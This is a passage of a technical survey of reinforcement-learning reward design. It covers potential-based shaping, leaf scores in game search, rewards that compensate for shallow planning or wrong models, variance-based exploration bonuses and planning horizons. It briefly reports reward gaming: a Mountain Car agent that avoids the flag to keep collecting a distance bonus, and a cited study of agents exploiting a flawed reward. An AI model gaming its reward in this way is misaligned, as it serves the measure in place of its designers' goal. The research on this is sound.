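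$$1 - \alpha(1-\gamma) = 1 - 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.999,$$

so it takes about 690 steps to halve. It still disappears in the end.

A potential-based bonus loses its influence in the same way, even though the agent receives it forever. Once the shaped learner's estimates settle at the true values minus the potentials, the bonus no longer affects any comparison between actions.

A penalty for eating worms has a lasting effect because it changes the quantity the agent is estimating. The agent gets better at avoiding worms with experience, and would still avoid them after a million steps. This does no harm as long as there are fish to catch. If the designer is unsure whether her advice is right, she may prefer starting values, which the agent can learn to ignore.

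### Scoring the end of a search

Agents that plan raise a similar choice. A chess program can't search to the end of the game, so it looks a certain number of moves ahead and adds a score for the position it reaches, a method that Sorg traces to Shannon's work in 1950. These final positions are the leaves of the search tree. If $L(s)$ is the score for a leaf and the program looks $H$ steps ahead, the value of a line of play is

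$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H L(s_H).$$

The designer could instead drop the leaf score and add a potential-based bonus with $L$ as the potential. The potentials in the middle cancel again, and the value becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H L(s_H) - L(s_0).$$

The extra term depends only on the present position, so it doesn't affect which line looks best. Every leaf score therefore has a matching reward, but not every reward has a matching leaf score. For example, if two equally long routes lead from the same start to the same end and one passes a pit, a reward can favour the safer route, whereas a leaf score adds the same amount to both.

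Sorg, Singh and Lewis, who published this comparison in 2011, found that the extra freedom doesn't help a planner that works out every branch exactly up to its horizon. Such a planner lacks only the value of what comes after the horizon, and a leaf score equal to the true value of the state supplies it. Planners that work from samples also make errors earlier in the tree. When they pick the best of several noisy estimates, they tend to pick one that is too high. UCT, a popular method that simulates many lines of play and gradually concentrates on the promising ones, also includes the poor moves from its early simulations in its estimates. A reward can correct for these errors because it can act at any depth, not only at the end as a leaf score does.

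They tested this in small mazes with eight pits, where a simulated fall can badly distort the estimate for a good route. With a planner that drew two samples per action, freely chosen rewards beat leaf scores at every depth. Leaf scores equal to the true values worked worse with a three-step search than with a one-step search, because the deeper tree contained more errors that the leaf scores couldn't correct. In a version without random slips, UCT with learned rewards behaved almost optimally at every depth they tried.

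The maze rewards had a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state, while the leaf scores had only one for each state. In his thesis, Sorg made a fairer comparison in the board game Othello. The reward and the leaf score were each a sum of 64 weights, one for each square. The agent played against a fixed UCT opponent that used only the result of the game as its reward, and both players simulated 100 lines of play before each move.

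When the players looked 2 moves ahead, the learned reward did no better than the leaf scores. At 16 moves, it beat all of them. At 32 moves, the difference between the best reward and the best leaf score was not statistically significant. Sorg suspects that 100 simulations are too few for such long lines, so errors overwhelm both methods. He expects the learned reward's advantage to return with more simulations, but he did not test this.

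One of the leaf scores got worse with training at 16 and 32 moves. Its learning method was designed to estimate the true value of each position, without accounting for the planner that would use the estimates. The methods that adjusted their weights according to how well the whole agent played improved steadily. This suggests that a designer should fit a leaf score to the planner too, even if she doesn't change the reward.

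### Neural networks

Training a neural network on one state changes its estimates for others. The equivalence still holds exactly if the designer leaves the network as it is and adds $\Phi(s)$ to its output as a fixed term. By the same algebra as before, the network is then trained on the same errors as one that receives the bonus, so its weights change in the same way. If she instead pretrains the network until its outputs resemble the potential, she changes its weights, and later updates will affect it differently.

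*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends the constant case to neural networks. Adding a constant $b$ to every reward raises all the true values by $b/(1-\gamma)$. If a network's outputs start near zero, this makes its initial estimates too pessimistic by about that much, and subtracting a constant makes them too optimistic. The argument is approximate because an untrained network's outputs are only roughly zero and training moves them towards the true values only on average.

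Sun and colleagues found uses for both directions. When an agent learns only from a fixed dataset, pessimism keeps it from choosing actions missing from the data. For an agent that can explore, a negative shift sped up learning in a maze with a single reward at the far corner, and it worked better than a bonus for rarely visited states. They explain that an agent receives a novelty bonus only after visiting a new state, while optimism makes the state attractive before the first visit. In a network, though, lowering the estimates for familiar states can also lower those for similar states the agent has never seen, so the optimism may disappear before the agent reaches them.

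More recent papers disagree about how much the equivalence matters in practice. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the equivalence's conditions "unrealistically strict" and cites work by Gupta and others showing that some forms of shaping provably speed up agents that learn a model of their world. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adapts the equivalence to agents that receive a different goal each time. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) proves it again for a potential based on progress through a task. These proofs assume idealised updates to separate value estimates, so they don't show what happens when one network stores all the estimates.

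Other designers use shaping with neural networks because it is convenient and doesn't change the best policy. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a world in which only 4 of the 25 cells ever affect reward, and random exploration finds them too slowly. The experiment was about agents that exploit a flawed reward, so the bonus could not add another flaw. A potential-based bonus met that requirement without requiring designers to write value estimates into the network.

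A bonus can also change during training, whereas a designer sets starting values only once. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, develops rewards that an expert tailors to the learner's current policy. The method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* updates its potential throughout training, relying on a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that such changes do not alter the best policy. Lidayan and colleagues object that this proof does not cover tasks divided into episodes. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the guarantees depend on details of the training system, such as whether it stores old experiences for reuse. If a stored bonus comes from an old potential, it no longer cancels against the new ones.

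### Shaping over histories

A potential that depends only on the agent's present state can't reward it for having learned something. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential depend on the full history $h_t$:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}).$$

The potential can now reflect the value of information as well as the value of opportunity. For example, it might count the states the agent has visited so far. The bonuses still cancel over a lifetime, so adding them doesn't change which way of learning is best on average. Lidayan and colleagues also prove the converse, that any other kind of bonus will mislead the agent in some environment.

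Their first test used a bandit problem with two arms and ten pulls. One arm paid with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and the agent didn't know which was which. A training algorithm adjusted a neural network over many such problems until it played them well. Early in training, the network explored too much. The researchers made the potential equal to the number of times the network had pulled whichever arm paid out first, which encouraged it to stay with that arm. Training then produced good play sooner and still reached the best strategy.

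When they gave the agent the same count directly as a reward, training never reached the best strategy. If the agent picks arms at random until one pays out, that arm will be the bad one one time in ten. An agent rewarded with the count then gets the most reward by continuing to pull the bad arm, however rarely it pays out again.

An ordinary learning agent usually ends up with a policy that depends only on the present state, and the theorem about ways of learning doesn't directly cover such policies. Lidayan and colleagues prove a second result for them. If the potential never falls and has an upper limit, it must eventually almost stop rising, and after that it can give no policy more than a tiny artificial advantage. In one demonstration, an agent faced 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, and the potential was the number of different levers it had tried. The agent tried more levers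 than it did without a bonus, and still settled on the rewarding one. By then the bonus had become a constant, which is harmless in a task without an end. By contrast, a bonus for varied behaviour made the agent keep leaving the rewarding lever to pull others.

They also tested three bonuses in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach a flag at the top of a hill. The car loses 1 point per step until it reaches the flag or has taken 200 steps.

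| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the bottom of the valley, paid directly | The agent avoided the flag so it could keep collecting the bonus |
| Potential equal to the present distance | The best policy was unchanged, but learning was no faster |
| Potential equal to the greatest distance so far, smoothed | The agent learned to reach the flag sooner |

The second bonus may have failed because it penalizes the car for rolling back, which the car must do to gain speed. The third bonus avoids this penalty because it uses the greatest distance so far, which never falls. If an episode ends early under the third bonus, the agent must receive all the bonuses it would have received in the remaining steps, or the length of the episode would affect the total.

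The same method prevents the noisy-TV failure. Lidayan and colleagues replaced the curiosity bonus with two potentials. The first was a fixed model's error in predicting the features of the current state, which gave unfamiliar states high potentials. The second was the highest accuracy the agent's own model had reached so far on a fixed set of examples, again with smoothing.

The agent now gains almost nothing by watching the TV. Both TV states have a first potential of 1, so with a discount factor of 0.95, each flip between them gives a bonus of −0.05. Moving from the fourth state in the line to the fifth, where the potential rises from 1 to 3, gives a bonus of 1.85. The second potential can't keep rising either, because random flips stay unpredictable however long the agent watches. In 20 training runs, the agent found the real reward sooner than it did without a bonus, and kept collecting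 it.

The researchers chose the fixed model's errors by hand, with the largest in the half of the line that contains the reward. The test therefore shows that this form of bonus is safe, but it is weaker evidence of how easily a designer could find such a helpful potential in a larger world. The researchers describe converting existing bonuses as straightforward but manual.

### Agents that cannot reach the best policy

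Preserving the best policy is a useful guarantee for an agent that will eventually find it. Sorg's objection is that many agents never will, because they have too little time, too shallow a search or a poor model. Lidayan and colleagues give a bound that shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. Take an agent that maximises its shaped reward over only the first $k$ steps. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and potentials between $-\phi_{\max}$ and $\phi_{\max}$, its loss compared with the best way of learning is at most

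$$2\gamma^k \left( \phi_{\max} + \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma} \right).$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and potentials of at most 5, an agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead loses less than 0.01. For an agent that looks 10 steps ahead, the bound on this loss is about 188, which guarantees very little because no agent could lose more than 200 in this setting.

A potential-based bonus can still help a short-sighted agent, as a good leaf score helps a chess program. The score helps because it suits the program's search, not because of the guarantee.

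Sometimes the agent needs a different goal, as Sorg's agent does when its lifetime is too short for it to benefit from fishing. A potential-based bonus can't supply that goal, because it leaves fishing as the best policy under the agent's reward, and the agent would choose fishing more often the better it learned.

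## Limited planning and wrong model structure

An agent that will never reach the best policy may need a goal suited to its particular weakness. In 2010, Sorg and colleagues looked for such goals in tiny simulated worlds where a bird eats worms. Their agents planned using counts of what followed each action. Modern systems work differently, so the experiments show how a changed reward can help, but not how much it would help today.

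For each weakness, they chose two or three features that might make up for it and searched for the best weights by running the agent with many candidate rewards. They measured the average number of worms eaten per step over 200 trials of 200,000 steps each. Learning speed hardly affects the score in such long lifetimes.

### Looking too few steps ahead

The agent is a bird on a 3-by-3 grid, where walls form three corridors that connect only on the left. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the right-hand end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can always see where the worm is.

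Going from the end of the top corridor to the end of the bottom one takes six moves. Eating takes another step, and the reward arrives on the step after that, so an agent that plans eight steps ahead can always find the reward. Direct calculation gives a best possible rate of one worm every 6.3 steps, or about 0.158 per step.

An agent that looks only a few steps ahead often finds no worm within its range. Every action then looks equally good, so it picks one at random. An agent that always acts at random eats only 0.006 worms per step in this world.

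Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the agent had not taken recently:

$$1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}.$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the agent last took action $a$ in state $s$. The bonus is 0 for repeating an action from the previous step and 0.9 for repeating one from ten steps ago, so the agent explores systematically instead of wandering.

They searched for the best weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent ignores its reward and acts at random, so no reward can help. At depth 8 or more, the designer's objective already produces the best behaviour and no other reward can improve on it, as the no-gain proof implies. The gain from changing the reward was largest between these depths. In some cases, an agent with the changed reward did at least as well as one that used the designer's objective and planned two steps further ahead.

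### Food the agent cannot see

In the next experiment, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only when standing on it. It still built its model as if its current observation contained all the relevant information.

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Designer's objective as reward | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 13 |
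| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 9 |

With the objective as its reward, the agent did far worse than one acting at random. According to Sorg, it tends to get stuck exploring the same location. After it finds a worm at the end of a corridor, its model assigns some probability to finding another there on every later visit, although the next worm is always in a different corridor.

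The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to the bonus for actions not taken recently. The bonus has to be this large to outweigh the model's false predictions of nearby food. It moves the agent on to the next corridor without correcting those predictions, which is enough to recover about 65% of the best agent's rate.

The best agent has a better model class. It remembers which corridor ends it has checked since its last meal and uses this to plan. In larger worlds, tracking every place where something might be can require far more memory and computation.

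Starting parameters would not have solved this problem, because their influence fades while the agent must keep searching. The same is true of bonuses that shrink as the agent gains experience. Sorg and colleagues point out that most earlier work on exploration bonuses aimed at fast learning followed by settled behaviour, whereas this agent does best if it never stops exploring.

### Places the model gets wrong

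An agent's model may also be accurate in most places and wrong in a few. In the Dark Room world, the worm alternates between the top-right and bottom-right corners. A dark room two squares tall lies between the upper and lower parts of the grid. The agent's location sensor gives the same reading in both squares, so moving up or down inside the room seems to do nothing. The model also ignores which side the agent entered from, so it predicts that the agent will sometimes come out on the other side. With the objective as its reward, the agent keeps going in and out on the same side, trying to reach the other.

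Sorg and colleagues gave the agent a penalty for being in places that its model predicts badly. For each possible outcome, the agent keeps a running average of its prediction error. The error is 1 minus the predicted probability if the outcome happens, and the negative of that probability if it doesn't. The penalty depends on the square of this running average.

Averaging before squaring keeps the agent from treating ordinary randomness as a fault in the model. Suppose a move succeeds nine times in ten and the model predicts this correctly. The error is +0.1 nine times and −0.9 once, which averages to zero. In the dark room, suppose the model gives a 50% chance of leaving at the bottom, but the agent has just entered at the bottom and leaves there too. The error is +0.5, and if this keeps happening, the running average moves towards 0.5. A penalty for surprise itself, like the one that sends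 a taxi on detours around Times Square, would apply in both cases.

A new agent's model is inaccurate everywhere, so the penalty alone could keep the agent from learning. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a small bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience.

The researchers tested the same agent in a second world, Windy World, where a fan blows away from the worm. In the fan's square, a move fails 95% of the time and the wind pushes the agent back. In the agent's model, the worm's location has no effect on how the agent moves, so the agent keeps trying to push through the wind when a longer route would be quicker. The table gives the worms eaten per step in each world, including when the researchers swapped the best rewards between worlds.

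| Agent's reward | Dark Room | Windy World |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's objective | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for the Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy World | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the difficult place | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The rounded reward has weights of 0.25 for eating, −1 for model error and 0.05 for novelty. The exchange works because the reward penalizes the agent wherever its own predictions fail, without specifying a location. That place is the dark room in one world and the fan in the other. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary test, and both worlds have a longer route that avoids the dark room or the fan.

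A planner chooses the route that scores best in its model, so it can easily choose a shortcut that exists only in that model. The penalty stops such shortcuts from scoring best. The designer can set up the penalty knowing only that the model will be wrong somewhere, not where or how.

But the agent also loses whatever it could have gained by understanding the difficult place. An agent that remembered how it had entered the dark room could walk through it, and Sorg thinks it probably would. The 0.0903 in the table is therefore a lower limit on what a better model could achieve. If the only route to food led through the room, a strong enough penalty would make the agent starve.

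The designer also has to know whether the agent can correct its errors. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) used the same measure of model error but let its weight be positive or negative. A positive weight sends the agent to places it predicts badly, which is useful if more experience will improve the predictions. In the dark room, more experience doesn't help because the model cannot represent what happens there.

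### A reward that can undo any model

With enough freedom, a reward can correct any wrong model completely. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, prove this for an agent that plans without a depth limit. Let $C(o,a)$ be any table of scores that ranks the right action highest for each observation $o$, and let $T$ be the agent's model, however wrong. The designer sets the reward to

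$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a) \max_{a'} C(o',a').$$

The subtracted term is the future value the agent expects under the wrong model. The planner adds the same amount back, so its final estimate for each action is exactly $C(o,a)$. It then acts as if it had looked up the right action in the table.

This makes the planner useless, because the reward already contains the whole policy. It also requires a separate number for every combination of observation and action, which means 135 in the worm world and would mean far too many in a large problem.

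The researchers tested the idea with a method that adjusts the reward while the agent is running. After each action, the method estimates how a small change in each reward weight would affect the designer's score, then moves the weights in the direction that should raise the score. They gave the agent a fixed model of the worm world that left out the walls between the corridors. The adjusted reward eventually made up for the missing walls at every planning depth they tested, but learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. The agent that didn't plan learned fastest because it never used the wrong model.

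A more compact reward used only the objective and a few measures of how recently the agent had visited places. With a correct model and a planning depth of 3 to 5, an agent with this reward reached the best performance sooner than one with the full table. At depths below 3, the agent with the compact reward never reached the best performance.

### A good prior without planning for what the agent will learn

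Even if a designer puts all her knowledge in the prior, the agent may not plan well enough to use it. One common shortcut is to plan in the average environment. For each action, the agent averages the probability of every next state over all the environments it considers possible, weighted by its beliefs. It updates those beliefs after each real step, but its plans assume they will never change, so it may never explore even with the right prior, as in the ten-pull problem.

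Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, designed a reward bonus that makes up for this. The bonus depends on $\sigma^2(s')$, the variance, across possible environments, of the probability that an action leads to state $s'$. This variance measures the agent's ignorance, not the randomness of the world, so it is zero if the agent is sure that a coin is fair.

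The derivation starts with Chebyshev's inequality, which says that a quantity differs from its mean by $\eta$ or more with probability at most $\sigma^2/\eta^2$. Adding this up over all next states, the chance that any of the averaged probabilities is wrong by $\eta$ or more is at most $\sum_{s'} \sigma^2(s')/\eta^2$. If the designer accepts a chance of $\rho$, she can solve for the possible error:

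$$\eta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}} \sqrt{\sum_{s'} \sigma^2(s')}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $S$ states, errors of up to $\eta$ can therefore make the agent undervalue an action by at most $\gamma S \eta/(1-\gamma)$. It may also be unsure of the immediate reward, whose standard deviation is $\sigma_R$. The bonus covers both errors:

$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}} \left( \sigma_R + \frac{\gamma S}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\sum_{s'} \sigma^2(s')} \right).$$

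With this bonus, the agent very probably overestimates what it could achieve, so it doesn't miss a good action because it knows too little about it. If it tries an action that turns out to be bad, what it learns reduces the variance, and the bonus shrinks.

In the ten-pull problem, the bonus for pulling the second arm is $\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the agent's probability that the arm pays and $\beta$ is a weight. With $p = 0.4$ this is $0.49\beta$, so the agent tries the arm if $\beta$ is above about 0.2. After one pull the agent knows whether the arm pays, so the bonus drops to zero and, unlike a fixed bonus on every pull, can't keep the agent on an empty arm. The agent therefore earns the full 6.7 on average.

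A weight of about 1.42 makes the agent choose correctly for every value of $p$, trying the arm if $p$ is above 1/11 and avoiding it otherwise. With 20 pulls, the corresponding weight is about 2.12, because the agent has more time to use what it learns. The best weight therefore depends on the future value of information, which this planner doesn't calculate.

### The guarantee

Sorg and colleagues also prove a limit on how long the agent can perform badly. Let $C(s,a)$ be the number of times it must try action $a$ in state $s$ before the bonus there becomes negligible. With probability at least $1-4\delta$, the agent's policy is within $4\varepsilon$ of the best one for the actual environment on all but a limited number of steps. Up to a constant factor, that number is

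$$\frac{\sum_{s,a} C(s,a)}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2} \, \ln\frac{1}{\delta} \, \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

The proof assumes that the prior is right and that trying one action never increases the number of times the agent must try another. The proof also covers a version of the agent that replans only after it has tried some action often enough.

An informative prior can make $C(s,a)$ much smaller. If the agent knows that the world is deterministic, it needs to try each action only once in each state. If its prior treats each state-action pair separately and allows for randomness, the number of tries grows with the square of the number of states.

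The guarantee compares the agent with one that already knows the environment. It doesn't show that the agent does as well while learning as a Bayes-optimal agent would. As with asymptotic optimality, an agent can meet this standard by exploring more than is worthwhile.

### The Chain and the wumpus

Sorg and colleagues first tested the bonus on the Chain, a standard problem with five states in a row. One action moves the agent forward and gives a reward of 1 each time the agent takes it at the far end. The other returns the agent to the start and gives a reward of 0.2. Each action has the opposite effect 20% of the time. The best policy is always to go forward, but an agent that doesn't explore tends to keep taking the action that gives 0.2.

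Dividing the published totals for 1,000 steps by ten puts them on the same scale as these rewards. On that scale, an agent that knew the Chain would average about 368. With a prior that contained almost no information, the agent scored 346.5 with the variance bonus and 307.8 with no bonus. But it scored 346.2 and 343.0 with two simpler bonuses based on how often it had tried each action, and these differences from the variance bonus are within the margin of error. When the prior contained more information about the random slips, the problem became so easy that nearly every method did well.

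Hunt the Wumpus is a better test of the bonus. The agent explores a 4-by-4 cave that contains a monster called the wumpus and an unknown number of deep pits. It can smell the wumpus from a neighbouring square and feel a breeze next to a pit, but neither clue gives a direction. The agent has one arrow and gets a reward of 1 for killing the wumpus. Missing or dying ends the game with a reward of 0, and every other step gives a reward of -0.01. Each cave is new, so the agent can't learn from dying.

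All the agents had the correct prior and updated it correctly. They differed only in how they planned:

| Planning method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Average environment, variance bonus | 0.508 |
| Average environment, bonus proportional to $1/n$ | 0.293 |
| Average environment, bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 0.291 |
| Average environment, no bonus | 0.266 |
| Best case among 20 sampled caves (BOSS) | 0.183 |

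Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried an action. Without a bonus, the agent usually walked in a straight line until it detected a breeze, then shot towards the largest unexplored area. BOSS plans as if it could choose the most convenient of several caves sampled from its beliefs, so it immediately turned and shot as if the wumpus were in front of it.

A count doesn't show whether trying an action would teach the agent anything useful. With large count-based bonuses, the agent spent most of its time on safe, uninformative actions, such as turning in circles. The variance bonus uses the prior, which connects a smell in one square with the wumpus's possible positions in others. All the knowledge about the cave is in the prior, and the reward gives the agent a reason to collect the evidence that its planner undervalues.

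The bonus isn't perfect, as the agent sometimes kept looking for pits after it had found the wumpus. Sorg and colleagues also searched for the best weight for each bonus, although the variance bonus worked well over a wide range of weights. They did not test a perfect planner in the cave, so it isn't clear how much of the loss from poor planning the bonus recovered.

### The bonus under a wrong prior

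*A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (Kawaguchi and Araya-López, 2013) compared five methods on the Chain, running each 100,000 times with almost no prior information. The variance bonus, which relies heavily on the prior, came last, averaging 326.4 even with its best weight. The paper's own method, which plans as if the agent had already seen some favourable results, came first with 347.5.

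They then gave the agents increasingly confident priors that every next state was equally likely, which is false in the Chain. The ranking reversed, and the variance bonus now seemed to do best while their own method did worst.

They explain that the variance bonus is designed for good performance in the actual environment, so it makes the agent explore even when exploring isn't worthwhile under the prior. This wastes time if the prior is reasonable but helps if it is misleading. The bonus also fades slowly. In a problem like the Chain, it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so about a fifth of it remains after 25 tries, whereas a bonus proportional to $1/n$ has fallen to a twenty-fifth.

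The ranking under a reasonable prior is less certain than 100,000 runs would suggest. Sorg and colleagues had reported 346.5 for the same bonus on the same problem, also with a nearly uninformative prior. The two reports differ by almost as much as the gap between first and last place, so details of the set-up evidently matter. Exploration also isn't penalized much in the Chain, as Kawaguchi and Araya-López point out. The extra exploration might be fatal in a cave full of pits.

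In these tests, the variance bonus performed best with a weight of 4.9. The formula gives a weight of about 8,500 for the guarantee to hold with 90% probability in the Chain. Sorg, too, notes that the best weight is usually much smaller than the theorem requires. The agents that performed well therefore did not have this guarantee.

In a recent experiment, the value of such bonuses depended on how far ahead the planner looked. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that pursues only reward with one that also values information. With a discount factor of 0.99, valuing information raised the success rate by 7 percentage points in a diagnosis task and by 22 in a bandit task. With 0.9 or 0.95, the gain disappeared because both planners looked too few steps ahead to benefit from a series of observations. On a simpler problem, both succeeded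 at least 99% of the time with every discount factor. By the no-gain proof, a 22-point gap is possible only if the reward-only planner is bounded or its reward measures something other than success.

### Paying for the search

Most of these comparisons leave out the computation used to find the reward. In the planning-depth experiment, for example, Sorg and colleagues tested candidate rewards by running the agent for 10,000 steps at a time, and they repeated the search at every depth. Using that computation for deeper planning or a better model might have helped the agent more.

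The objection is weaker if the agent will use the reward for a long time, or if the same reward works in many worlds, as the exchange between the Dark Room and Windy World suggests. But it still applies to a designer with a fixed amount of computing time and only one task.

Bratman and colleagues tested this case. They say a reward gives "weak mitigation" if it improves a bounded agent when the computation used to find the reward is ignored, and "strong mitigation" if it still improves the agent when that computation is counted. Their agent divides its computing time between learning which reward leads to the best results by the designer's objective and planning with the current reward. They compared it with an agent that spent all its time planning with the objective, and measured the processor time each used per decision.

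The agent that learned its reward did better when time was short. The conventional agent overtook it at the following points:

| Task | Planner | Milliseconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Small foraging grid | Full search, 3 to 11 steps ahead | 0.22 |
| Larger grid with pits | UCT with a correct model | 8 |
| Grid with dark rooms | UCT with a wrong model | 2 |
| Taxi that collects and delivers passengers | Simulated trips with a correct model | 4 |

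These times depend on the computers of 2012, but the pattern agrees with Sorg's results on planning depth. In the small grid, looking 11 steps ahead with the objective is optimal, so time spent learning a reward is wasted. When the agents had to learn their models of the grids with pits and dark rooms, the agent that learned its reward stayed ahead at every setting tested, partly because the rewards encouraged it to explore.

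In the taxi task, no single reward helped much, so the agent had to learn which reward to use in each state, in effect choosing a series of subgoals. This worked when the agent had a correct model. It did badly when it also had to learn the model, perhaps because the planner kept changing while the agent was still learning which rewards suited that planner.

The largest test used Othello on 6-by-6 and 8-by-8 boards. Each agent played 30,000 games against a fixed opponent in each of 12 trials. With the same planning settings, learning the reward could nearly double the time per move. When the agents had equal time per move, the one that learned its reward searched fewer lines of play or looked less far ahead, but it still played better.

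So the objection doesn't always hold, even when the agent has to use its own processor time for the search. But Bratman and colleagues compared learning a reward mainly with deeper planning. They did not give the conventional Othello agent a learned leaf score, which would have been another way to use the time. In the small foraging grid, they also offered the agent a reward based on its distance to the food. This gave it useful knowledge from the designer that took no processor time to find.

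Sorg and colleagues made a rougher comparison between changing the reward and changing how finely the agent represents its state. They used the Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links that must swing its tip above a line. The agent divides each angle and speed into intervals. A finer resolution, with more intervals, describes the arm more precisely but slows learning. Adding the tip's height to the reward helped at every resolution except the coarsest, and at many resolutions it helped more than switching to a better one did. The comparison doesn't count the effort of searching for a better reward or resolution.

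A designer who cares how much computation an agent uses can also include that in her objective. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) gives the example of a solar panel controller that uses some of the electricity the panel produces. If the reward is the energy collected minus the energy used for computing, the agent can learn when further computation is worth the energy.

### Planning less far with a poor model

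More planning doesn't always help, even when computation is unlimited. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate a model from limited data and then plan as if it were correct. They found that such an agent can do better by the designer's measure if it discounts future rewards more heavily than the designer does.

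The cause is overfitting, where the agent fits its plans to chance patterns in the data. With a discount factor of 0, only immediate rewards matter, so if the agent knows the rewards and there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts. As the discount factor rises, more policies are optimal under at least one possible model. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and Jiang and colleagues prove that at least 256 of them can be optimal if the discount factor is high enough and the rewards are not all equally good. The more policies the agent has to choose from, the more likely it is to pick one that looks good only because of errors in its model.

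They turn this into a bound on the agent's loss. Let $\gamma_d$ be the designer's discount factor and $\gamma_a$ the agent's, which is no larger. Suppose the agent has seen $n$ results of each action in each state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_d} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma_a}\right) + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma_a)^2} \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \ln \frac{2SAN}{\delta}},$$

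where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $N$ is the number of policies that can be optimal with $\gamma_a$. The difference in brackets is the cost of looking less far ahead than the designer does, and it shrinks as $\gamma_a$ rises. The remaining term is the cost of relying on a wrong model, which grows with $\gamma_a$ and shrinks with more data.

The bound is too loose to use for choosing a discount factor. For ten states, two actions, 20 results per action and $\delta = 0.1$, it is lowest when $\gamma_a$ is 0. In simulations on 1,000 random worlds of this size, where the designer's discount factor was 0.99, an intermediate value of $\gamma_a$ worked best. As $\gamma_a$ rose, the agent's plans kept improving according to its own model, but in the actual world they improved at first and then got worse. The best $\gamma_a$ increased as the agent received more data.

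If the model is accurate, shortening the planning horizon can save time but cannot improve the plan, and it may make the plan worse. According to Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, how much worse depends on features of the rewards and of the way the environment changes.

Shortening the horizon also gives the agent a different goal from its designer's. The designer has to set only one number, but it affects every decision equally. In the Dark Room, a shorter horizon would make the agent short-sighted everywhere because of an error in one room, whereas the penalty for model error changes behaviour mainly near that room. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a compromise in which the agent learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state, and plans less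 far ahead where they build up faster. This agent learned considerably more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

In 2026 tests, the best planning horizon was still fairly short with modern neural network models. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon on four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. Planning 20 steps ahead took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long as planning the usual 6, and lowered performance on three of the tasks by 8.8% to 85.8%. *Certified World Models* (2026) estimates how far ahead a learned model of the Acrobot can make reliable predictions. For two versions of the model, the limits were 82 and 156 steps, but the best planning depths were half those limits, at 41 and 78 steps.

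Improving the model's predictions doesn't always improve the plans either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three learned models on a navigation task. The less accurate a model's one-step predictions were, the better it worked for planning over long distances. A possible reason is that the more accurate models led the planner to commit to extreme actions, but the models also differed in how much of the past they could use, and three models are too few to separate these explanations.

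## What happens to built-in knowledge when the agent or the environment changes

The rewards that made up for shallow planning and wrong models suited one agent in one kind of world, but designers often reuse their work in a new setting, such as another building, or with a faster planner. Sorg expects rewards to still work after such changes more often than stored values or policies do, because a reward affects behaviour through the agent's model of the world. If the world changes and the agent updates its model, the same reward produces new behaviour.

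Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching food, with a discount factor of 0.99. The food is 5 steps away through a door and 12 steps away by a longer route. Then someone locks the door. A planner that learns about the lock takes the long route immediately, while an agent with a fixed policy of using the door walks into it forever. A Q-learner whose stored values favour the door has to unlearn them, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it walks into the door about 70 times before it tries the long route, even if its estimate for that route was already correct.

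The Q-learner had the right reward throughout, so a good reward isn't enough for quick adaptation. The agent also needs a way to turn the reward into new behaviour, either by planning with an up-to-date model or by learning again from experience. Sorg acknowledges this drawback. His evidence that rewards carry over is thin and comes mainly from swapping rewards between the Dark Room and Windy World.

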